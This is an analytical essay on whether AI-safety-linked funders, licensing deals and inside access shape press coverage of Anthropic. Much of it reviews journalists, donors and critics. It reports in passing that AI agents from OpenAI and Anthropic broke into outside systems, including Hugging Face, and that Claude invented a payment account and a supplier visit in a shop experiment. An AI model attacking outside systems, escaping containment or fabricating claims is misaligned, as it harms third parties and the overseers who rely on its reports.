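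Tarbell's own requests don't exempt Anthropic either. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects, the first of which is accountability reporting on frontier AI companies. The others include military AI, jobs and China. In its 2025 appeal, Tarbell said reporters could check whether companies follow their own safety policies, which could embarrass Anthropic more than a lab that has promised little. On lobbying, though, Tarbell's example was Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, and a reporter who looked only there would miss Anthropic's lobbying.

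Tani judged that fellows had produced articles critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and some that were positive about AI. He was wary of the programme himself, and advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an ideological organisation. Semafor, his employer, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. But Tani described only one article in detail, NBC's about OpenAI, so his judgement is weaker evidence than a set of matched articles would be.

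People whom fellows interview have also praised them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell on Manifund. He wrote that its journalists read the research first, made fewer factual errors than most and asked critical questions about its limitations. His praise counts against the idea that fellows simply repeat what AI researchers tell them. But he belongs to the same field as Tarbell's donors, and interviewees may find it easier to respect reporters who take their subject seriously.

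Transformer, the newsletter that Tarbell publishes, gives funders no part in editorial decisions, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*. When it compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents, it treated the two companies alike. That is weak evidence of impartiality, because the article was mainly about the American safety institute and naming both companies did Anthropic very little harm.

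The Washington Examiner also objected to The Argument, an American opinion magazine that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on abundance and economic growth. The magazine later published an article headlined "We need to be able to sue AI companies" and a favourable review of a book arguing that AI companies are risking human extinction. Both arguments apply to Anthropic, so the coverage is more consistent with a donor's fear of AI than with loyalty to one lab.

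In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, which would allow a fairer comparison. A researcher could compare how fellows and colleagues in the same newsrooms covered the two disclosures. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was larger, so a difference in the number of articles would prove little. It would be more revealing if fellows named OpenAI in their headlines but called Anthropic only "an AI company", or quoted outside critics about one and not the other, while their colleagues treated both alike.

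### Tarbell's grants to NPR

Tarbell now gives money directly to news organisations as well as paying fellows. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. Its earlier reporting grants were between $1,000 and $20,000, but most of the new ones will be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to Abu-Fadel. NPR, the American public radio network, received $250,000 for a team that reports on politics, money and power. Its new podcast *Machine Gods* received $480,000.

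The podcast's hosts are Kevin Roose, formerly of the New York Times, and Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer. NPR (2026) announced the show in September and quoted Roose's complaint that most AI coverage is "either cheerleading or doomsaying". Roose told Semafor that Newton had previously worked with Tarbell through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions.

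Newton has a closer tie to Anthropic than Tarbell's donors do, because his fiancé works there. He has disclosed this on his ethics page since 2025. When Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, came on the show in November 2026, Newton repeated the disclosure and said that Buchanan now advises Anthropic, so listeners could allow for both ties. A test of deference should look at Newton's relationship before Tarbell's grant, since bad news for Anthropic could directly affect his household.

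The podcast became part of a wider allegation that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued publicly with Anthropic over chip exports to China, resigned during a scandal. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Kevin Bass, a critic of what he calls the "Anthropic Network", counted 16 pieces on the story by seven current Tarbell fellows and four by a former fellow. Five of the podcast's first 11 episodes covered it. Transformer's editor had called on Huang to resign.

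Bass's counts, which Freedom Bunker relayed, don't establish that the money influenced anyone, because Bass gave no figures for reporters without Tarbell's support. The New York Times broke the story, and every business desk had reason to cover it because it involved Huang, the head of one of the world's most valuable companies. Tarbell announced its NPR grants a month before the podcast first covered Huang, so the grants were unlikely to be a reward for that coverage. Freedom Bunker conceded that no grant record links money to a particular article or episode.

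Disclosure varied. The podcast credited Tarbell at the end of at least two of the episodes, and a Dispatch reporter's biography mentioned its support. Transformer's article calling for the resignation had no note about funding. Transformer promises to disclose when it covers its funders, and Nvidia isn't one. Readers might still have wanted to know that Transformer's main funder gets its money from people who had invested in one of Huang's public opponents.

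### Vox's Future Perfect and a former Time editor

Future Perfect is a section of the news website Vox that covers many of the subjects effective altruists care about. It began in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Vox later told readers that the BEMC Foundation also helps fund the section. It said the foundation's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic and has no say in the section's articles.

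This tie is more direct than Tarbell's, since the foundation helps to pay for Future Perfect itself, but Vox discloses it. Future Perfect published both Vox's 2023 article about Anthropic's trust and Kelsey Piper's critical reporting on OpenAI. The two covered very different conduct, so comparing them is not a fair test of favouritism. The trust was new in 2023, and nobody yet knew whether it would restrain the company. A fairer test would look at how Future Perfect described OpenAI's non-profit board when the board was new, or how it has covered Anthropic's trust since 2023.

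Time, which also ran a cover story on Anthropic, had hosted four Tarbell fellows by late 2025. Its former executive editor, Naina Bajekal, is now director of communications at Coefficient Giving, the fellows' main donor. She told Tani that Coefficient Giving was not involved in coverage decisions and had every reason to believe that Tarbell and its newsrooms followed good editorial standards. Her work at Time gave her unusual knowledge of newsrooms, but she made these statements on the donor's behalf.

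As with the patent examiners, her move would matter here only if she had expected a job at the grant-maker while she could still influence Time's coverage of its causes, and Tani does not report that she did. The hire also has an ordinary explanation, since critical coverage in Politico had bothered the grant-maker and it was hiring more people with communications experience.

Nathaniel Popper, formerly of the New York Times, spent six months researching AI with Tarbell's support and then joined Bloomberg as an editor. An editor can affect many more articles than a fellow, so a researcher who counted only fellows' articles would miss any influence of this kind.

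The field is so small that a neutral judge can be hard to find. When Tani asked a leading expert on ethics in non-profit media about the Tarbell fellowship, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### The Omidyar Network

The Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, makes investments as well as grants. It supports journalism about technology and reportedly holds shares in Anthropic. Those shares would give it a financial reason to prefer gentle coverage of the company.

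One of its grantees is the investigative news site Proof News, whose *Donors* page lists the Omidyar Network's responsible technology programme alongside supporters such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Proof News says it keeps full authority over its articles and separates news decisions from all sources of revenue.

Proof News has published serious criticism of Anthropic. In July 2024 it reported with Wired that Anthropic, Apple and Nvidia had trained AI on subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos without their creators' permission. Creators objected, and Anthropic was in the headline. The Omidyar Network's support for Proof News is therefore weak evidence that it wanted to protect Anthropic.

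A single article can't rule out subtler effects, such as an editor deciding not to start a second investigation. But it is better evidence about donor influence than the funding itself, because the reporters had to decide whether to publish something that might hurt a company in which their donor reportedly had a stake. Critics who list the Omidyar Network's grants as evidence of capture should also mention the article.

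### What OpenAI and Microsoft pay newsrooms

AI companies also fund journalism directly. In 2023 OpenAI committed $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news in the United States, and offered up to $5 million more in credits for its technology. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft together promised up to $10 million to a programme at the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity, that helps local newspapers hire AI specialists. Half of that was in credits and software. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* allows gifts from companies and says philanthropy must protect editorial independence "both real and perceived".

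OpenAI's cash gift to the American Journalism Project alone was slightly larger than everything Coefficient Giving is reported to have given Tarbell. The gift also came directly from an AI company, whereas Tarbell's money came from donors who had invested in one. By the standard that critics apply to Tarbell, newsrooms that took OpenAI's money had a more direct conflict of interest.

OpenAI and Microsoft mainly paid newspapers to use AI, for example to search archives or find subscribers, while Tarbell pays reporters to write about it. A local newspaper may never investigate OpenAI, so its gratitude to the company may never affect an article. But a newsroom that depends on free credits could find it hard to stop using the product, and its managers might be less eager to publish a claim that the product is unsafe.

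Licensing deals involve much more money. OpenAI pays Time, the Guardian, Vox Media and other publishers to use their journalism in its products. The Wall Street Journal reported that its owner's deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, 25 times what Tarbell plans to spend on its newsroom grants by the end of 2027. Publishers who hope to renew these deals have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even though the money is payment for something of value rather than a gift. Microsoft has also sponsored a news feed at Semafor, the outlet that questioned whether newsrooms should take Tarbell's money.

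Time, the Guardian and Vox Media have therefore had income from OpenAI while hosting reporters whose donors had ties to Anthropic, which makes them good places to look for either kind of influence. If publishers were protecting their income from OpenAI, their staff reporters should be less critical of OpenAI than reporters at newspapers without a licensing deal. If Tarbell's donors were protecting Anthropic, Tarbell fellows should be less critical of Anthropic than staff reporters in the same newsrooms.

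## Reporters given inside access to Anthropic

Only Anthropic can let reporters into its offices, and three long articles came out of such visits. Roose's *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), published in the New York Times, described the weeks before the company released Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot. The New Yorker published a profile, Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?*, in February 2026. A month later Time ran a cover story by Billy Perrigo and Harry Booth, and Booth's *Behind my first TIME cover* explains how they reported it.

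| Article | Access | Limits the writer mentions |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, July 2023 | Several weeks of interviews and product meetings, and early use of the chatbot | None |
| New Yorker, February 2026 | Visits over a period of months, starting in May 2025 | Eight of the company's ten floors were off limits, and he had an escort even to the bathroom |
| Time, March 2026 | Three days at headquarters and nearly a dozen interviews | None in Booth's account |

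### Kevin Roose's weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited Roose after he had a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. That conversation may already have made him receptive to Anthropic's warnings, so we can't tell from the tone of his article how the access affected him.

The article contains much that a press officer would have preferred to leave out. Roose reported that Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, that Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Muehlhauser's board seat is a closer tie than most of those critics cite, since he had published his list of ideas for American AI policy only three months earlier. Roose also covered Sam Bankman-Fried's investment of more than $500 million and a fund-raising document, leaked to TechCrunch, which suggested that Anthropic wanted up to $5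 billion to build a model ten times as capable as any then available.

He asked why people so afraid of AI didn't stop building it. The only outside critic he named, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, said that stopping was the one responsible course for a developer who truly believed in the danger. Dario Amodei gave three answers:

- Researchers need powerful models in order to study the dangers of powerful models.
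- Some discoveries that make models more dangerous also help to make them safer.
- If everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only reckless people would build it.

Roose found the third answer less convincing than the others and compared it to the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. Anthropic's main safety method uses a second model to check whether the chatbot follows a written list of principles, and Roose admitted he had "no clue" whether it worked. Yet he ended by calling the company's anxiety reassuring.

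His evidence doesn't support that ending very well. In his weeks at the office, he could learn whether employees were sincerely worried, but not whether their worry made the product safer than a rival's. In his short tests, Claude worked about as well as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with similar limitations and slightly stronger guardrails. Like the embedded reporters in Iraq, Roose wrote mostly about particular people. He describes an employee who can't sleep and another who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade at 20%, but he includes only one named outsider who can say whether any of this should reassure readers.

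### What stayed in the notebook

Roose went back to his notes in November 2026, the week Anthropic went public. In NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), he said he was shocked by how many scoops he had "sat on". Employees had told him that all the co-founders held equal shares. He later reported this as news when he read it in the company's stock-market filing. Employees had also told him that the company's long-term plan for getting computing power was to play Google and Amazon off against each other.

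Leaving out the second fact probably helped Anthropic, since a customer bargaining with two suppliers wouldn't want either supplier to read about it. Roose explained that Anthropic, with about 150 employees and no security at the door, didn't seem to him like a real company. His explanation is plausible because he also left out the founders' shareholdings, and that omission did not obviously help Anthropic.

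Roose's notes were harsher about the business than his article was. He wrote that he didn't know why anyone would invest in a company like this. One of perhaps two people on the business team had told him that their job was to make money so that the researchers could save the world. In the article, he called Anthropic "a formidable rival to giants like Google and Meta". The two assessments don't contradict each other, since a lab can be strong in research and very bad at selling, but the article gave readers a more impressive picture of the company than his notes did.

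Roose also didn't learn during the visit that Anthropic was close to collapse after Bankman-Fried's arrest. He said he hadn't known because the people he met were projecting confidence. They talked to him for hours about the end of the world, but the company declined to comment when he asked about Bankman-Fried's stake.

### The New Yorker's profile

Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and watched Anthropic's experiments on Claude. He acknowledged that he saw little of the building. He wrote that the lobby had the candour of a Swiss bank, and described guards in black who stopped him when he went to the wrong doorway.

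In one of them, Claude ran a small shop from a fridge in the lunchroom. It sent money to a payment account it had made up and claimed to have visited its supplier at the Simpsons' home address. Employees talked it into discounts, and it lost 17% of its net worth in one day by selling tungsten cubes too cheaply. These funny, specific failures count against the idea that Lewis-Kraus wrote an advertisement. But Anthropic had set up the shop to find out how Claude would fail, and letting a visitor laugh at its product also makes a company look honest. A failed experiment that Anthropic wanted to keep private would be a harder test of his access.

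The outsiders in the published extract disagree about language models more than about Anthropic, and none is included to judge whether the company keeps its promises. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, recommends admitting that nobody yet knows what these models are. Lewis-Kraus contrasts her with enthusiasts such as the investor Marc Andreessen and sceptics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* dismisses chatbots as a parlour trick with numbers.

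A reader who writes academic books made a more pointed objection beneath the extract. The reader quoted an introduction to the article in which Lewis-Kraus vouched for the integrity of nearly everyone he had met, and complained that the article never mentioned Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The reader had a personal stake, saying that nine of their own books had been taken, and is the only source for the claim about the omission. If the claim is right, the omission is a serious flaw, because a writer who vouches for people's integrity should mention the best-known evidence against their employer, even if an article about a model's inner workings could otherwise reasonably leave out a copyright case.

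Another commenter objected to the New Yorker's phrase about putting Claude on a "therapy couch", arguing that such language helps the sales pitch. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* recommended the profile as entertaining and cleverly structured, but opened with a parody in which the writer hears a song about the apocalypse from a laptop and wonders what the machine knows. A writer who spends months among people who gossip about Claude may well start to talk about it as they do. Lewis-Kraus resisted this at least at the start of the profile, where he called a language model "a monumental pile of small numbers".

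By the time he gave interviews about the article, the biggest news about Claude had come from elsewhere. Texas Public Radio (2026) introduced him by citing a Wall Street Journal report that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not confirm or discuss this.

### Time's cover story and the missing disclosure

Booth went to San Francisco to find out how Anthropic used Claude to speed up work on Claude's successors. Then the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the article became largely about that dispute. He and Perrigo phoned Defense Department officials and people familiar with both sides of the talks. TIME published the cover story on 11 March 2026, along with the full transcript of its interview with Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations for the Pentagon, according to its author page *Harry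 Booth*. Readers could therefore check Anthropic's account against its opponent's, which gave them much more than the single outside critic in Roose's article.

Booth publicly thanked an Anthropic press officer for "deep access" and for not avoiding hard questions. He thanked his editors and fact-checkers in the same paragraph, so this may be simple courtesy. Still, it suggests he valued the relationship, as any reporter who hoped to get access again would.

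The media newsletter Breaker complained that the story championed Anthropic while dwelling on OpenAI's links to the Trump administration and on ChatGPT's safety problems. As an example of breathlessness, Breaker quoted a passage saying that Anthropic's tools were so good that each release shook the stock market.

Writers who hadn't spent three days inside Anthropic were making similar claims. In February, Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* linked a $300 billion fall in software and financial shares to a legal product from Anthropic, and said the company's coding tools went beyond anything its much larger rivals had launched. The columnist had interviewed an Anthropic engineer but doesn't mention visiting the company. So the view in the passage Breaker mocked seems to have been a common opinion in the business press that winter. The column doesn't help assess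 the other half of the complaint, about OpenAI, which depends on whether Time's reporters judged the two companies' dealings with the Pentagon by the same standard.

Breaker's second complaint was that the article should have disclosed a job Booth held before he joined Time. Breaker names the job only to paying subscribers. Time's author page lists him as a reporter in its London bureau and gives no earlier career, and neither does his own post about the story. The public part of the complaint is therefore an allegation that he once held some relevant job. Readers would need to know if he had worked for Anthropic or one of its investors, but a job with no connection to AI companies would hardly matter.

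Time does disclose at least one current tie of this kind. Another reporter's author page, TIME's *Tharin Pillay*, lists his support from the Tarbell Fellowship. But a note on an author page is easy to miss, and a policy on current funding doesn't cover previous jobs. If there was something to declare, Time could easily have added a line at the end of the cover story.

Booth has since written about both companies, including July 2026 articles on OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face and on an Anthropic advertisement that many people had found tone-deaf. The summary under the second headline said the campaign was also "more candid than most AI marketing". That reading is generous but may be right. Booth's coverage of a similar blunder by OpenAI would show whether he is equally generous to that company.

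### A host whose fiancé works at Anthropic

Casey Newton, Roose's co-host on the podcast Hard Fork and now on Machine Gods, has a much closer tie to Anthropic than any of the visiting reporters because his fiancé works there. He discloses this on Platformer's ethics page and on air, and continues to cover the company. He opened the November episode about Anthropic's early days by telling listeners about the relationship.

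He mentioned the job but not whether his fiancé owns shares, a detail that matters more than it used to. The Week's *Anthropic: The 'responsible' AI company?*, a round-up of commentary published after the flotation, says that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees are now millionaires. An employee's partner may therefore have a large financial interest in the share price. Listeners could easily miss this if they hear only that someone "works for" a company.

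Roose is a useful comparison in that episode because he has no such relationship. Newton called Roose's 2023 article "great" and said that Anthropic's early panic no longer looked silly. Roose described the staff as incredibly smart and farsighted, which was warmer than anything Newton said about them. His 2023 notes were just as admiring of their sincerity, so he had formed that view years before the podcast. Newton's engagement can't explain why both hosts were friendly, though it might affect which stories about Anthropic he suggests, and listeners couldn't detect that.

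NPR disclosed at the end of the segment that Anthropic is a financial supporter of the network, but didn't give an amount. This tie is more direct than the Tarbell grant behind the podcast, since the money comes from the company the hosts were discussing. NPR would have done better to mention it at the start, as Newton did with his.

### Brian Merchant's criticism

The technology journalist Brian Merchant thinks Anthropic's reputation is a marketing success. WNYC's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, a June 2026 episode of the media programme On the Media, featured him discussing how the company came to be known as the ethical one. According to the programme, this image won Anthropic a place at the Pope's presentation of his encyclical on AI and seemed to be paying off in a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In his own article, Merchant accuses Anthropic of using "AI ethics slop" to manipulate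 the Pope and overtake OpenAI.

If he is right, profiles of anxious, thoughtful employees help sell the product even when they include criticism. Roose had already reported in 2023 that some sceptics saw the labs' warnings as an indirect way to advertise how powerful their models were. He also wrote that Anthropic's "safety obsession" had improved its image and given its executives more influence with lawmakers.

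Roose reports that Anthropic had built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it, and he says employees feared misuse. An outsider can't verify that motive, but the delay counts against the theory that the fear is only marketing. It gave OpenAI a head start that a company interested only in publicity would have wanted for itself. Merchant's argument doesn't depend on the fear being fake, however, because sincere people can run a very effective marketing campaign, and their sincerity may itself attract paying customers.

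The press hasn't uniformly accepted the company's warnings either. In June 2026 the New York Times, which had published Roose's report, ran an opinion article by the computer scientist Cal Newport that was sceptical of Anthropic's report on AI building its own successors. The blog West Coast Stat Views, which usually has nothing good to say about the newspaper, called the article essential reading in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). But a sceptical opinion piece doesn't correct a soft news report, because different people may read each, and an opinion writer seldom has new facts about what the company did.

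### Visits compared with leaks

Editors have good reason to accept an invitation from Anthropic, because reporters learn things inside that they can't learn outside. Roose's visit let him sit in on product meetings and hear employees estimate the odds of catastrophe over lunch. It also let him put the strongest criticism to the chief executive and print the answers, so readers could see that one was weak.

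The documents that most embarrassed Anthropic did not come out through inside access. TechCrunch got the company's 2023 fund-raising plan from a leak. In March 2026 The Information obtained a memo in which Amodei told staff that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company hadn't given "dictator-style praise to Trump". Albergotti (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo pushed officials to carry out their threat against the company. Amodei apologised the next day and said the memo didn't reflect his considered views.

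Access didn't stop Roose and Time's reporters from printing damaging material, but they took it from others' leaks and didn't find it during their visits. Reporters can also describe life inside the company without visiting. Bloomberg Opinion's column described the twice-monthly talks that staff call "Dario Vision Quests" and quoted people close to the company on its "cult-like" atmosphere.

Employees can lose their jobs for leaking to reporters. More than ten current and former employees spoke to the Washington Post for an investigation that Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD* summarises in Vietnamese. One former employee said Anthropic had looked into a leak of Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East and dismissed the person it identified as the source. Anthropic declined to comment on the investigation. Companies commonly punish leaks, and Anthropic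 has secrets worth protecting from foreign spies. Still, when fewer employees dare to talk, reporters depend more on the press office and have more to lose by annoying the people who run it.

The same summary mentions private meetings that Anthropic holds with scholars, think-tank experts and media figures, but doesn't identify the attendees or the terms. These meetings may matter more than the visits. Readers can allow for a reporter's three days in the building when the magazine announces them, but a columnist may write about AI for months without readers knowing that Anthropic gave them a private briefing. Outlets could easily fix this by disclosing such meetings as they do free trips.

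### Comparing coverage of Anthropic and its rivals

In the month of Anthropic's flotation, The Week filled a round-up with sharp criticism from four large outlets, although Dyck and Zingales's argument about booms would lead one to expect soft coverage. Jasmine Sun wrote in the New York Times that Anthropic would spend the proceeds on reaching self-improving AI before its rivals. In the Washington Post, Nitasha Tiku quoted a former employee who said that many staff thought gaining more power was the responsible thing for the company to do. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg wondered whether Amodei would sacrifice safety for quarterly sales, as Facebook had put growth ahead of its users after its own flotation. Charlie Warzel of the Atlantic criticised Anthropic along with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

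These articles show that large outlets were willing to print criticism of Anthropic when access to it was most valuable. They don't show how common such criticism was, because The Week picks articles to illustrate a debate. Breaker's complaint concerns one favourable article, so it doesn't show how common favourable coverage was. Neither source is a content analysis, in which coders rate a large sample of articles by fixed rules.

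A fair test would start with events common to several labs, such as a new model, a weakened safety policy or a security failure, and collect every article about them from a fixed list of outlets. Coders would record whether each article included the least flattering relevant fact, how near the top that fact appeared, and whether the reporter quoted a critic with no link to the company. They should work from copies with the companies' names removed, because anyone rating AI coverage today probably already has an opinion of Anthropic.

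Such a study could compare Anthropic with OpenAI and Google fairly well, but isolating the effect of reporters' visits would be harder. Suppose 60% of ordinary articles quote an independent critic and 45% of articles based on visits do. A researcher would need about 170 articles of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and no lab invites that many reporters inside. For visits, it is more realistic to read matched pairs of articles closely. If Booth or Lewis-Kraus spent as long inside OpenAI as he did inside Anthropic, readers could compare what he asked at each lab, whom he phoned afterwards and which claims he accepted without checking.

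## Critics of Anthropic from the same community

If shared friends and worries make people less critical of Anthropic, the effect should be strongest among writers and researchers who use the same forums as its staff and fear the same disasters. In the 2025 EA Forum dispute, some of them criticised how Anthropic's leaders talk about effective altruism. Others have criticised things that matter more to the company, including contracts that kept former employees quiet, a draft law it offered to Congress, and its part in the race to build more powerful AI.

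### Kelsey Piper and OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a long-standing member of the effective altruism community, covered AI for Vox's Future Perfect. In May 2024 she revealed the terms of an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to her summary, quoted in Willison (2024), it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

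Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* sets his apology beside Piper's follow-up story, which drew on company documents, including some signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove he read them, but it made his denial harder to accept. Less than a week after the first story, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and began releasing most former employees from the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

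This was excellent reporting, but we can learn little from it about deference to Anthropic. By 2024 the friends critics worry about had mostly left OpenAI, so a story that embarrassed OpenAI was unlikely to upset them. Whether anyone would ask Anthropic the same question was a harder test of the community.

### Anthropic's own non-disparagement terms

Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, wrote there that summer that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep them secret. Nanda confirmed this from his own experience in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. He had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and signed such an agreement in return for a cash payment. He had no equity that the company could threaten to take away. Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked.

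Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had included them in severance agreements by default, but had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. Piper's first story on OpenAI had appeared two weeks earlier, so her reporting may well have prompted the change.

McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka answered that the ones he knew of were perfectly clear and forbade it, and he asked whether McCandlish's statement was a lie. McCandlish did not deny in a later reply (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*) that Anthropic had used confidential agreements, and he said that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

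OpenAI's terms were much worse, as some forum users pointed out in Anthropic's defence. Employees who refused to sign could lose past earnings at OpenAI, whereas at Anthropic they gave up a severance payment. But Habryka didn't excuse Anthropic on those grounds, and he kept pressing after a co-founder had apologised.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives.

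Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to an Axios interview relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held OpenAI shares, which could have given him a reason to damage a rival, but he attacked both companies. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He objected to the AI race itself, so his resignation isn't evidence that Anthropic broke its own safety rules.

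Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He evidently kept his job after saying so, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* still called him an Anthropic safety lead in late November.

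Casey Newton also covered Coxon's post prominently in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). He opened the column by disclosing his fiancé's job at Anthropic, and he credited Coxon with moving the risk of extinction to the centre of public debate. But a post with 159 million views would have been hard to ignore, so the column is only weak evidence of independence.

Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with Coxon on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable, the report was based on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Fox News host Bret Baier asked about third-party involvement in the campaign. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

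If that report is right, Coxon's answer was misleading at best. But the reported evidence covers only help with getting interviews after his post went viral, not planning his resignation or writing his posts. The firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and fierce critic of effective altruism, so its clients don't all come from one faction. Even if safety advocates had organised the whole campaign, they would have been attacking Anthropic, not deferring to it.

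### The draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge, and that the law would override some state rules on AI safety.

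Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community, responded the next day with *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He admitted he had not had time to read the bill and was relying on people who had. He argued that Anthropic seemed to fear the government enforcing rules against it more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against anyone.

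Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, read Anthropic's proposed bill and said it made him "viscerally angry". He thought passing it would leave people less protected against catastrophes than existing law does. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI was milder, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and giving Anthropic some credit for proposing one when other frontier labs had not. He still found it weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

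Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then answered the main objections in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

| Part of the draft | Objection | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| A judge must approve any order to halt a model | The judge must weigh harm to the developer, but the bill doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model running (Calvin) | Courts should guard against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power |
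| The risk must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified (Mowshowitz) | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Federal law overrides some state powers | States could not suspend a dangerous model (Calvin) | It will revise the wording |
| Evaluators need no government licence | They will compete to be the least bothersome (Bullock) | It is considering ways to stop labs shopping for easy evaluators |

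Cimino had a partial answer on Hugging Face, because the draft would require developers to report a model that escaped containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with another change, which would let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally. But he still thought the company had missed the main point, that it had offered Congress a weak compromise when support for stronger laws was growing.

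Anthropic's recent experience offers a more sympathetic explanation for the draft. The Trump administration had blacklisted the company in February and forced its newest models offline in June. Bullock wrote that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them. Piper, who had exposed OpenAI two years earlier, made the same point more harshly, writing that Anthropic was "terrified" of giving the executive branch a flexible way to make it stop.

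The most telling criticism came from Transformer, because its publisher's largest donor gets most of its money from two early investors in Anthropic. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the company's draft bill put business interests ahead of safety and could prevent stronger regulation later, though he praised its provisions on company security. The article appeared a month before Anthropic went public, when the company had a great deal to lose from doubts about its commitment to safety. If donor money made Transformer protect Anthropic, this would have been an obvious time to do so.

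### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin was not satisfied with Cimino's statement. On 19 October he wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. He listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was:

- Four concerned its growth: a team to design its own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the growing share of AI development that Claude leads.
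- Two concerned its safety policies. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, and had written a second, weaker framework for complying with the law.
- Three concerned its dealings with government. It had told Congress that Claude's attacks on outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, had commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and had circulated the draft bill.

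Amodei replied at length two days later. He called the first four ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them.

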